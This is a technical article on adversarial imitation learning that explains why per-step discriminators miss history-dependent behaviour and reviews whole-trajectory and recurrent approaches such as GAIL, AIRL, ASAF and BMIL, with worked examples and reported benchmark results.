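# Recurrent and history-conditioned discriminators for adversarial imitation learning

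## What a per-step discriminator misses and what history adds

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the imitator, learns a behaviour from recordings of a demonstrator, which can be a person or another machine. Many papers call the demonstrator the "expert". The imitator learns a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability based on what the imitator has observed. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, observe that some tasks require the demonstrator's precise trajectory, meaning the full sequence of observations and actions in one episode, while in others any route to a similar end result will do.

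The simplest method, behavioural cloning, uses supervised learning on the recordings to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. Its errors compound, because one slightly wrong action leads the imitator into a situation that the recordings cover thinly, where the next action is likely to be worse. Adversarial imitation learning reduces this problem by letting the imitator act in the environment during training. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the imitator's, and the imitator earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's.

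The usual per-step discriminator takes as input a single state-action pair or a single transition from one state to the next. It can learn that a human driver rarely brakes on an open road, but not that a driver who has braked once tends to brake again a minute later, because no single step contains both events.

### The GAIL objective

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, set out the standard formulation, usually shortened to GAIL. They work in a Markov decision process, a model of an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Let $D(s,a)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon use the reverse convention, in which $D$ is the probability of the imitator; later papers often flip it.) The objective is then

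$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the imitator's policy and $\pi_E$ the demonstrator's. The expectations run over the steps that each policy produces, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. The term $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours randomness. Ho and Ermon left it at zero in all but one of their tasks.

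Training alternates between the two networks. The imitator runs in the environment to produce new trajectories, and the discriminator takes a gradient step to better distinguish them from the recorded ones. A reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the imitator's policy, using the discriminator's output as the reward.

The game itself comes from image generation, where Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out what the best discriminator looks like. In the imitation setting, write $p(s,a)$ for the frequency with which the demonstrator produces a given pair and $q(s,a)$ for the imitator's frequency. That pair contributes $p\log D + q\log(1-D)$ to the objective, an expression that peaks at

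$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a)+q(s,a)}.$$

With $D^*$, the value of the game equals, up to constants, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between $p$ and $q$, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same.

GAIL gives the imitator a reward of $-\log(1-D)$ at each step, which equals $\log(1+p/q)$ under the optimal discriminator $D^*$. This reward is high for steps that the demonstrator takes more often than the imitator and low for steps that the imitator overuses. Once $p=q$, $D^*$ is 1/2 for every state-action pair, so the reward is $\log 2$ at every step and no longer favours any action over another.

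### Occupancy measures

The frequencies $p$ and $q$ are rescaled versions of a standard quantity. The occupancy measure of a policy is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t=s,\; a_t=a),$$

the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. To picture it, cut every recorded episode into single steps and tip them all into one heap, with late steps counting for less. The heap is the occupancy measure, and nothing in it tells which step followed which. GAIL compares two such heaps.

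A policy is history-dependent if its next action may depend on the history, meaning everything observed and done up to the current step. It is Markov if its next action depends on the current state alone. By a classical result, every history-dependent policy has a Markov policy with the same occupancy measure. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of online lecture notes, gives the recipe: in each state, choose each action as often as the original policy chooses it there on average, so that

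$$\pi'(a\mid s) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho_\pi(s,a')}.$$

Wu (2023), in *MDPs and (PO)MDPs*, proves a version that holds at each time step separately, provided that the Markov policy may change over time. The proof is a short induction, which begins with both policies starting from the same distribution of states. If the two state distributions agree at step $t$, the state-action frequencies agree as well, because the Markov policy copies the original policy's average action frequencies in each state at that step. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state distributions agree again at step $t+1$. Wu points out that this last inference would fail if the environment were not Markov.

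Textbooks have reported the result for decades, as Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023), in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, remark. Their own contribution is a general treatment of continuous state spaces, along with cases where the equivalence breaks because the occupancy is infinite. (The discounted case seems to be older: *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits it to work from the 1990s onwards.)

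When a task's reward is additive, the total is the sum of the rewards at each step, and its expected value is $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected total under any such reward, so memory gives no advantage. Other objectives do not decompose this way. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) also counts the variance of the total, and so has to consider policies that act on an augmented state. Mutti (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, showed that Markov policies are not sufficient in general for an exploration objective that scores the spread of states within a single trial.

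Faithful imitation is another of these exceptions. Ho and Ermon's argument that GAIL can copy a demonstrator exactly relies on a theorem that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. The theorem holds among Markov policies that stay fixed over time, the only class they consider. Many policies with memory can share one occupancy measure and still differ in their trajectory distribution, the probability that a policy gives to each complete trajectory. Such policies are not unusual. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) mentions ensembles as an example, and an ensemble that picks one member at the start of each episode and keeps it is enough to create this ambiguity.

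### Two small examples

Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, left and right, and each episode lasts $T$ steps. The demonstrator picks left or right at random at the start and repeats that choice until the end. The imitator flips a fair coin at every step to choose its action. This is the Markov policy that the recipe produces from the demonstrator's behaviour.

At every step both of them go left with probability 1/2, so the best per-step discriminator outputs 1/2 for every input. Whole trajectories look very different. The demonstrator produces only two, all-left and all-right, with probability 1/2 each, while the imitator produces every one of the $2^T$ possible sequences with probability $2^{-T}$. A convenient measure of the gap is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Here it equals the demonstrator's excess on its two sequences:

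$$2\left(\tfrac12 - 2^{-T}\right) = 1 - 2^{1-T}.$$

At $T=10$ the distance is 0.998, so with equal numbers of trajectories from each side, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + distance)/2 = 0.999.

Two consecutive steps are enough to show the difference. The demonstrator's two steps always match, while the imitator's match half the time, and the distance between the two distributions of pairs is already 1/2.

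A better discriminator does not by itself produce a better imitator, though. An imitator that always goes left has the wrong frequencies at every step, yet its trajectory distribution is at distance 1/2 from the demonstrator's, compared with 0.998 for the coin-flipper. A discriminator with a longer input can therefore push an imitator without memory away from the correct frequencies. Giving memory only to the imitator does not help either. Under a per-step discriminator, an imitator that repeats its first choice and one that flips coins receive identical rewards. If $\lambda$ is positive, the entropy bonus favours the coin-flipper, which makes ten random choices, over the faithful copy, which makes one.

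In the other example, the evidence is further apart. At step 1, a cue appears, red or green with equal probability. The next $k$ steps are neutral and identical. At the last step, $k+2$, the demonstrator chooses left if the cue was red and right if it was green, while the imitator chooses at random.

A window that stops before the last step contains nothing that depends on the policy. A window that starts after the cue contains neutral steps and perhaps a final action, which is left half the time for both parties. Only a window of $k+2$ steps holds the cue and the action together. There the demonstrator produces two of the four combinations with probability 1/2 each, the imitator produces all four with probability 1/4 each, and the distance is 1/2. For episodes of ten steps, so that $k=8$, the best achievable distances are these:

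| Input to the discriminator | Repeated choice | Delayed cue |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0 | 0 |
| Two consecutive steps | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nine consecutive steps | 0.996 | 0 |
| The whole trajectory | 0.998 | 0.5 |

The zeros in the last column depend on an even split between the cues. If red came up 70% of the time, the demonstrator would finish by going left 70% of the time, and a per-step discriminator could detect an imitator that finishes by going left only half the time. It would then reward an imitator that goes left 70% of the time regardless of the cue.

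### Longer inputs and the ideal discriminator

In both columns, the distance never falls as the input grows, and this holds in general. A discriminator with a longer input can always ignore everything outside the shorter step or window and give the same output as a discriminator with only that shorter input. The best discriminator on the longer input is therefore at least as good as the best one on the shorter input. Since GAIL's objective is a maximum over discriminators, the divergence between demonstrator and imitator can only stay level or rise as the input gets longer. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that processing a sample, including deleting part of it, cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

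A history-conditioned discriminator takes more than one transition as input. Windowed discriminators take a fixed number of consecutive steps. Recurrent discriminators process the steps in order and carry a learned memory forward. Whole-trajectory discriminators produce a single output for a complete episode, whatever their architecture.

A recurrent discriminator often scores one action at a time, given the history up to that action. In the ideal case, this test is as strong as scoring the complete episode. Let $h_t$ be the history up to and including the state at step $t$. At the last step $T$, the pair $(h_T, a_T)$ is the whole trajectory, so an imitator that matches the expert's distribution of this pair also matches the expert's trajectory distribution. (If the recording also includes the state after the final action, that state follows the same environment dynamics for the imitator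 and the expert.) Pairs from earlier steps are the beginnings of the same trajectories, so their distributions then match too.

Wu describes the same move as a way to simplify decision problems: treat the history as the state. No history can occur at two different steps, so a heap of history-action pairs retains the order that a heap of state-action pairs loses. The ratio of the two trajectory probabilities also takes a simple form, because the environment's transition probabilities appear in both and cancel:

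$$\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)} = \prod_{t}\frac{\pi_E(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

Any difference between demonstrator and imitator over a complete trajectory $\tau$ is thus a difference in how they choose actions given the history.

All of this concerns the best possible discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the optimal discriminator for models of unlimited capacity, and they acknowledge that real networks lack these theoretical guarantees. The data-processing inequality doesn't determine what a network of a given size will learn after a given amount of training. A longer input contains more evidence, but also more irrelevant detail and more material that a network can use to memorise individual recordings. Matching whole trajectories can also take far more demonstrations than matching frequencies. The discriminator's output also tends to saturate on long trajectories. In the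 left-or-right example with ten steps, the ideal discriminator outputs 0 for every mixed sequence, whether the imitator changed direction once or nine times.

### Hidden states and demonstrators with memory

The past can matter because the environment hides something. In a setting with partial observability, the current observation does not reveal the full state. Wu's example is a patient with diabetes whose true blood glucose nobody sees; there is only a noisy reading on the days when the patient takes one. A good policy has to draw on earlier readings. It can keep the whole history, or it can compress the history into a belief state, which holds the probability of each possible hidden state given everything observed and done so far. After action $a_t$ and a new observation $o_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule updates the belief $b_t$:

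$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto P(o_{t+1}\mid s')\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s).$$

Sometimes a short window of states can replace the full history. If the next state depends only on the current state and the one before it, two consecutive states contain all the information that a single state lacks.

History can also matter because the demonstrator is non-Markovian, meaning that its next action depends on the history and not only on the current state. A demonstrator can be non-Markovian even when the environment is fully observed. In the repeated left-or-right choice, this is the only reason history matters, because there is only one state and the belief state is trivial. The first action still determines all the others, so a discriminator that received the belief state and the current action would do no better than a per-step one.

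The cue example fits either description, depending on what happens after the final action. If a door opens only when the action matches the cue, the environment's hidden state includes the cue, and the imitator's failure shows one step later. The demonstrator's door always opens and the imitator's stays shut half the time, so a per-step discriminator can detect that the door is shut too often. If nothing in the environment depends on the match, the failure doesn't affect any later step, and a discriminator can detect it only if its input extends back to the cue. Per-step discriminators can therefore catch memory failures that affect later steps. Benchmark tasks probably feature these failures most, because such tasks usually reward visible success.

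### Human demonstrators

People presumably have both kinds of memory. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) concede that a human policy "might not be exactly markovian", and describe a person who sits idle for a while, perhaps thinking, before the relevant action. Suppose the person always waits exactly ten steps before acting, and the state doesn't change during the wait. The recordings then contain ten idle steps for every action, so a Markov imitator that matches these per-step frequencies acts with probability 1/11 at each step. Its average pause is correct, but it acts at once 9% of the time, and about one time in seven it waits for more than twenty steps, which the person never does.

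Orsini and colleagues varied more than 50 design choices to see which ones matter, training over 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks. One choice was the discriminator's input, which could be a single state, a state-action pair, two successive states, or a state-action-state triple. A plain feed-forward network processed the input in every case. The study didn't test inputs longer than one transition, so it provides no evidence for or against them.

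The design of Orsini and colleagues' study would in any case have made longer inputs hard to assess. Following earlier work, they kept only every twentieth state-action pair of the demonstrations, which left no consecutive steps to form a window. They also scored the agents by average return, which sums per-step rewards, so a memoryless imitator that matched the demonstrator's occupancy measure could score as well as a perfect copy of the demonstrator.

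Orsini and colleagues' results on human data are relevant, but they come from only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. With human demonstrations, training worked better with smaller discriminators and benefited more from regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting accidents of its data. They suggest that a discriminator overfits more easily to the idiosyncrasies of a person than to those of a trained policy. If so, longer inputs could make the problem worse, since a complete human trajectory has more idiosyncrasies than a single step. They also conclude that machine-made demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, which is a reason for caution about any history-conditioned discriminator tested only on synthetic demonstrations.

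This matters to someone who deploys an imitator because people in the same role behave acceptably, and who wants it to stay within what those people would do. Someone who cares only about task reward can ignore most of it. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a drug once a day, in the morning on half the days and in the evening on the other half. An imitator that matches these frequencies but has no record of the morning gives the drug with probability 1/2 on each occasion. The patient then gets a double dose on a quarter of the days and no dose on another quarter, although the nurse might have taken any of the individual steps. A small total variation distance between the trajectory distributions would rule this out, because if the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of any event, however many steps it spans, is at most $\varepsilon$ higher under the imitator than under the demonstrator.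 Matching per-step frequencies gives that assurance only for events within a single step.

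## Scoring whole trajectories: Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting and its predecessors

Discriminators that judge complete trajectories are as old as GAIL. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) applied the optimal discriminator $p/(p+q)$ to complete trajectories, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of a trajectory $\tau$ under the demonstrator and the imitator. An ordinary discriminator has to learn this whole expression from examples. Finn and colleagues fill in $q$ using the imitator's action probabilities, which can be computed from its network, so the discriminator only has to learn $p$.

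For $p$ they borrow a model from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a cost function from behaviour. In that model a trajectory becomes exponentially less likely as its cost $c_\theta(\tau)$ rises, which gives

$$D_\theta(\tau)=\frac{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}}{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}+q(\tau)},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Finn and colleagues prove that training with this discriminator is equivalent to guided cost learning, an earlier algorithm for inferring costs. The best cost function no longer depends on the current imitator, and they suggest that this could make training more stable.

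The cost of a trajectory in this model is the sum of the costs of its steps, so the discriminator scores the whole trajectory but can't relate one step to another. In the left-or-right example, the demonstrator picks a side at random and keeps to it for ten steps. A trajectory with five lefts and five rights always has a cost equal to the average of the all-left and all-right costs, so no choice of step costs can make both of the demonstrator's trajectories likely and the mixture unlikely.

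### Variance and the retreat to single transitions

Estimating $Z$ means averaging $e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}/q(\tau)$ over the imitator's trajectories. Finn and colleagues warn that this average can have very high variance if the imitator fails to cover trajectories to which the model assigns high probability. Longer trajectories make the problem much worse. Suppose the model goes left with probability 0.55 at every step and the imitator with probability 0.5. Each step then multiplies a trajectory's normalised weight by 1.1 or 0.9, with equal chance. The weight always averages 1, but its variance after $T$ steps is $1.01^T-1$, which is 0.01 for one step, 1.7 for 100 steps and about 21,000 for 1,000 steps. Estimating the average with a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes one trajectory of one step, about 170 trajectories of 100 steps or about two million of 1,000 steps.

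Finn and colleagues describe mixing demonstrations into the sample to keep the weights from exploding. If the current model also estimates the demonstrator's density, the normalised weight equals $2D_\theta(\tau)$ and cannot exceed 2. However, the weights of long trajectories cluster near 0 and 2.

Finn and colleagues did not test their proposal. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did, under the name GAN-GCL, and found that it worked badly. They write that full trajectories can give "high variance estimates" compared with single state-action pairs. Their own method, AIRL, therefore applies the same idea to one step at a time:

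$$D_\theta(s,a)=\frac{e^{f_\theta(s,a)}}{e^{f_\theta(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a learned score and $\pi$ the imitator's policy. The imitator's reward is the discriminator's log-odds, $f_\theta(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Fu and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated control tasks, with 50 demonstrations from a trained policy and five runs each. All methods had the same number of samples from the environment. The mean scores were as follows (higher is better):

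| Task | GAN-GCL (whole trajectories) | GAIL (single steps) | AIRL (single steps) | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −261.5 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 460.6 | 1358.7 | 1238.6 | 1537.9 |
| Swimmer | −10.6 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 141.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | −670.7 | 1642.8 | 1839.8 | 1811.2 |

On Swimmer the trajectory-level method did no better than a random policy, which scored −11.5. Besides variance, Fu and colleagues suggest that a discriminator trained over trajectories "easily overfits" and gives the policy a poor signal, but they ran no experiment that separates the two explanations. Overfitting is plausible because, if an episode lasts 1,000 steps, 50 demonstrations give a per-step discriminator 50,000 examples of the demonstrator's behaviour and a whole-trajectory discriminator only 50.

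Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, give another reason why adversarial methods usually match single steps. A discriminator that judges full trajectories gives only one reward per trajectory, while standard reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for rewards that depend on a single transition. The alternatives they name are stochastic search and black-box optimisers, which adjust a policy using only its score per episode. (Policy-gradient methods can also learn from one score per episode, but every action in the episode then shares the credit.) Single-step matching remains in use, and *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) still bases its theory on the occupancy measure.

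Arenz and Neumann's difficulty lies in the imitator's update. A method that needed no reinforcement learning would avoid it.

### How ASAF removes the reinforcement learning step

Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020) proposed *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (ASAF), whose discriminator contains two policies. One is the imitator's current policy $\pi$, which stays frozen while the discriminator is trained. The other, $\tilde\pi$, stands in for the demonstrator's unknown policy and is the only part trained.

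The discriminator compares the probabilities $P_{\tilde\pi}(\tau)$ and $P_\pi(\tau)$ that the two policies give to a trajectory. As in any such comparison within one environment, the transition probabilities cancel, and so does $P_0$, the distribution of starting states:

$$D(\tau)=\frac{P_{\tilde\pi}(\tau)}{P_{\tilde\pi}(\tau)+P_{\pi}(\tau)}=\frac{\prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

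Computing the discriminator's output doesn't require knowing the environment's dynamics. It requires only the probabilities that $\tilde\pi$ and $\pi$ assign to the action at each step, with each policy's probabilities multiplied along the trajectory. Equivalently, the discriminator's log-odds are the sum over steps of $\log\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$.

Training repeats three steps. The imitator collects trajectories with $\pi$. The discriminator learns to distinguish them from the demonstrations using the usual cross-entropy loss, which updates $\tilde\pi$. The imitator then copies $\tilde\pi$ into $\pi$. Training uses no reward or reinforcement learning algorithm.

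Theorem 1 of the paper justifies the copying. For any frozen policy $\pi$, the best discriminator has a $\tilde\pi$ that gives the same product of action probabilities as the demonstrator on every trajectory. If the imitator adopts this $\tilde\pi$, the discriminator's output is 1/2 everywhere and the objective reaches its minimum, $-\log 4$. Solving the discriminator's problem therefore also solves the imitator's. The proof optimizes the value for each trajectory separately, so it assumes that some available $\tilde\pi$ can attain all those values at once.

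The construction has since reappeared in generative modelling, where there are no environment dynamics to cancel. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) fine-tunes image generators by using the same formula to compare a learnable model with a frozen copy, and *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) applies that objective to text. In the driving system *RAD-2* (2026), a transformer also reads a whole candidate trajectory, but it scores the expected outcome instead of comparing likelihoods, so it does not belong to this family.

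### How close ASAF is to behavioural cloning

A gradient step on the discriminator's loss raises the probability that $\tilde\pi$ assigns to the actions in each demonstrated trajectory, with weight $1-D(\tau)$, and lowers it for the actions in each imitator trajectory, with weight $D(\tau)$.

Just after copying, the two policies are identical and both weights are 1/2. The imitator's trajectories then contribute nothing to the gradient on average, because action probabilities sum to one and so the gradient of a policy's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples. This leaves half the gradient of behavioural cloning. *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (2014) proved the general result for any model that learns to distinguish data from samples from a fresh copy of itself. If the copying happened at every gradient step, training would follow a noisy version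 of the likelihood gradient, as *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) explains.

ASAF makes between 10 and 50 passes over its data before each copy, so only the first update in each cycle matches behavioural cloning in expectation. In later updates, the weights differ between trajectories and the imitator's own mistakes begin to affect what it learns. Barde and colleagues argue that learning from generated trajectories protects the method from compounding errors. They may be right, but the two methods are related, so behavioural cloning with the same network is the most informative baseline for ASAF.

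### Saturation

The weights can also shrink too early when the products are long. Suppose the demonstrator takes the same action at all 100 steps of an episode, while the imitator takes it with probability 0.5. After a little training, $\tilde\pi$ takes it with probability 0.55, which is still far from the demonstrator. The ratio is only 1.1 per step, but $1.1^{100}$ is about 13,800, so the discriminator already assigns the demonstration a probability of 0.99993. The weight on the demonstration's gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.00007, so it now barely changes $\tilde\pi$.

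Shorter inputs delay this effect:

| Steps scored together | Product of ratios | Discriminator's output | Weight on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.524 | 0.476 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| 32 | 21 | 0.955 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 0.99993 | 0.00007 |

With 1,000 steps, a ratio of 1.01 per step is enough to produce a verdict more confident than the one in the last row.

Saturation slows learning but doesn't stop it, because copying resets every ratio to 1 and the next cycle starts with full weights. In the example, if each cycle stalled at a ratio of 1.1, the imitator would need about seven cycles to go from 0.5 to nearly 1, and each cycle requires fresh episodes. Within a cycle, any trajectory that the discriminator confidently misclassifies has a weight close to 1, so a few odd trajectories can dominate an update.

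### Windows and single transitions

Barde and colleagues also tested two versions that score shorter segments. ASAF-w cuts trajectories into windows of $w$ steps and treats each window as a complete trajectory. ASAF-1 scores single state-action pairs.

Cutting trajectories into windows introduces an approximation. Complete episodes start from the same distribution of states whoever is acting, so $P_0$ cancels. A window that starts mid-episode begins in a state the policy has led to, so the correct ratio should include how often the demonstrator and the imitator each reach that state. ASAF-w omits this factor. For example, if a window starts with the imitator's car on the hard shoulder, where the demonstrator never drives, the starting state alone identifies the imitator, but ASAF-w scores only how the car drives from there. Barde and colleagues acknowledge that ASAF-1's assumption of equal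 state frequencies is false until the imitator has recovered the demonstrator's policy.

Even with this approximation, the correct policy is still a fixed point of training, at least for a Markov demonstrator, because if $\tilde\pi$ and $\pi$ both equal the demonstrator's policy, their action probabilities agree in every state. The missing factor does affect the path training takes. Barde and colleagues also derived a single-transition method that accounts for state frequencies, called ASQF, but it did worse. It handled small problems but failed as the observations grew, up to the 960 numbers that describe a position in the game Pommerman. They suspect that the quantity needed to turn its scores into probabilities becomes too hard to learn.

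### What the experiments compare

The main experiments compare the three versions with GAIL, AIRL and SQIL, which gives a fixed reward of 1 to demonstrated steps and 0 to the imitator's. Barde and colleagues plot learning curves of average return but do not tabulate the imitators' final scores, so the returns below are the demonstrators'.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | Demonstrator's mean return | Window length in ASAF-w | Seeds |
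|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, MountainCar, LunarLander (discrete actions) | 10 | 200; −108; 277.5 | 64; 32; 32 | 10 |
| Pendulum, MountainCar, LunarLander (continuous actions) | 10 | −158.6; 93.9; 266.1 | 200 for each | 10 |
| Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | 25 | 3537; 5434; 7841; 5776 | 200; 100; 200; 200 | Not stated |
| Pommerman | 1 to 300 | 1 (always wins) | 32 | 10 |

On the six small tasks in the first two rows, all three versions quickly reached the demonstrator's return and stayed there, while the other methods sometimes improved and then got worse. Input length made little difference.

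It mattered on the four simulated robots in the third row. ASAF-1 and ASAF-w learned well, and the full-trajectory version fell clearly behind. Episodes last 1,000 steps on HalfCheetah and vary greatly in length on the other three, where a fall ends the episode. Barde and colleagues attribute the gap to the need to collect several episodes for every update, a simpler explanation than saturation, which would also predict this result. Full-trajectory ASAF gathered 25 episodes between updates, or 25,000 steps on HalfCheetah, whereas ASAF-1 updated after every 2,000 steps. ASAF-1 therefore made more than ten times as many updates from the same amount of experience, an advantage unrelated to what its discriminator could detect.

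In Pommerman, the imitator learned from a champion program from a 2018 competition and had to hunt down an opponent that moved at random. Behavioural cloning and all three versions of ASAF beat GAIL, AIRL and SQIL, which is consistent with the similarity between ASAF and behavioural cloning described above.

Barde and colleagues also tested whether ASAF-1 imitates its demonstrators or just learns to score well. They trained it on Ant with demonstrators of five skill levels, with returns from about 1,000 to 5,000, and the imitators' returns closely tracked those of their demonstrators. This rules out an imitator that simply maximises return, but it doesn't show whether the imitator reaches a mediocre return in the same way as its demonstrator, because no experiment in the paper compares their trajectories directly. The only human data are the MountainCar demonstrations, recorded by keyboard,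 and the paper also used return to evaluate imitation on that task.

### A whole-trajectory discriminator without memory

Barde and colleagues state that ASAF produces the same trajectory distribution as the demonstrator. This holds only if the demonstrator has no memory, because the policies they consider are Markov and do not change during an episode. The discriminator multiplies the action probabilities of these policies, so it cannot represent a non-Markovian demonstrator no matter how many steps it covers. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a theoretical study that measures imitation by divergences between trajectory distributions, calls a problem misspecified when no available policy reproduces the demonstrator's distribution.

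In the left-or-right example, suppose the imitator flips a fair coin at each of ten steps and $\tilde\pi$ goes left with a fixed probability $\theta$. Raising $\theta$ above 1/2 makes all-left trajectories easier for the discriminator to recognise but increases its loss on all-right ones, and lowering $\theta$ below 1/2 does the reverse. Two applications of Jensen's inequality show that the objective reaches its maximum at $\theta=1/2$. The best discriminator of this form therefore outputs 1/2 for every trajectory, and the objective equals $-\log 4$, its value for a perfect copy. Training stalls there, although an unrestricted classifier would tell the demonstrator and imitator apart 99.9% of the time. On this example, ASAF on full trajectories detects no more than a per-step discriminator does.

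The remedy is to let both policies depend on the history $h_t$, for instance through a recurrent network:

$$D(\tau)=\frac{\prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t\mid h_t)+\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

The environment's terms still cancel, even under partial observability, if the demonstrator and the imitator receive the same observations. In the example, $\tilde\pi$ can now learn to choose the first action at random and repeat it. Against the coin-flipper, the discriminator then outputs 512/513 for all-left and all-right and 0 for every mixed sequence. After copying, the imitator has the same memory as the discriminator. Using windows would require more care, because the network's memory at the start of a window has to come from the steps before it.

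Barde and colleagues tested only feed-forward policies. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis by ASAF co-creator Roy (2024), gives the limits of this line of work as the cost of demonstrations and the situations they fail to cover.

A recurrent version would have the same saturation problem, which would most weaken the training signal for memory. In the delayed-cue example, the demonstrator's last action depends on a signal from the first step. A $\tilde\pi$ that has learned this rule gives the correct action probability 1, while a guessing imitator gives it 1/2, so memory contributes only a factor of 2 to the trajectory's probability ratio. If 100 ordinary steps in the same episode differ by a ratio of 1.1 each, they contribute a factor of 13,800, which saturates the discriminator even without the last action. The gradient that would teach the rule then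 has a weight of at most 0.00007, except in the first updates after each copy, when ASAF is close to behavioural cloning with a recurrent network.

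## Where to put the memory: simulated robots with hidden velocities

If both the imitator and the discriminator need memory, each network can have its own or the two can share one. Gangwani, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Belief Representations for Imitation Learning in POMDPs*, tried both arrangements on simulated robots. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process with partial observability.)

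The experiments used six control tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, with every velocity removed from the observations. This left 5 of the 11 numbers for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 269 of the 376 for Humanoid. Each imitator had 50 demonstrations and 10 million steps of experience. The results are averages over five random seeds.

A discriminator needs only a short memory to recover the velocities, most of which it can get by subtracting one position from the next. Forward speed is harder because the standard observations omit how far the robot has travelled, but the discriminator can estimate much of it from how a leg's joint angles change while its foot is on the ground. The tasks therefore test whether a discriminator can use a few recent steps, but not whether it can connect distant ones.

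Gangwani and colleagues compared five designs:

| Design | Input to the imitator's policy | Input to the discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Current observation | Current observation and action |
| GAIL with stacked observations | Last four observations | Last four observations and current action |
| GAIL-RF | History, through its own recurrent memory | Current observation and action |
| GAIL-RR | History, through its own recurrent memory | History, through a separate recurrent memory |
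| BMIL (belief-module imitation learning) | History, through a shared recurrent memory | The same shared memory and current action |

The mean returns at the end of training were as follows (higher is better):

| Task | GAIL | GAIL, stacked | GAIL-RR | GAIL-RF | BMIL | Demonstrator (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted double pendulum | 109 | 1351 | 8965 | 9103 | 9104 | 9300 |
| Hopper | 157 | 517 | 955 | 2164 | 2665 | 3200 |
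| Ant | 895 | 1056 | −533 | 1612 | 1832 | 2400 |
| Walker | 357 | 562 | 400 | 3188 | 4038 | 4500 |
| Humanoid | 1686 | 1284 | 3829 | 2761 | 4382 | 4800 |
| Half-cheetah | 205 | −948 | −922 | 5011 | 5860 | 6500 |

Plain GAIL imitated successfully with full observations, so the missing velocities account for its low scores here. Stacking four observations helped little, even though it should have restored most of that information. On Half-cheetah, the return with stacking was −948, whereas a robot that stood still would score about 0.

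GAIL-RR nearly matched GAIL-RF on the pendulum and beat it by 39% on Humanoid, but scored far lower on the other four robots. Some of those gaps are thousands of points, so five seeds are probably enough to show that they are real.

GAIL-RF did well even though its discriminator can't infer velocity from a single observation. A likely reason is that velocity errors have visible effects. An imitator that misestimates its speed stumbles, and a per-step discriminator can detect a stumbling posture, just as it can detect that a door stays shut too often.

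Another experiment fits this account. Gangwani and colleagues hid the positions and kept the velocities, so the imitator had to add up velocities over time to estimate its posture, and GAIL-RF's discriminator could no longer observe posture. On Walker, GAIL-RF's return fell from 3188 to 1539, while BMIL's rose slightly to 4199. On the pendulum, GAIL-RF reached 4988 and BMIL 6578. However, hiding the positions also made it harder for GAIL-RF's policy to learn its memory, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the discriminator's missing information. It also didn't include GAIL-RR.

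All these scores are task returns. A Walker can earn the demonstrator's return with a different gait, or by switching between gaits when the demonstrator never does, and no experiment in the paper compares the movements. The table therefore shows which designs learn to run and balance without velocity readings, but not which discriminator would detect a long-range deviation.

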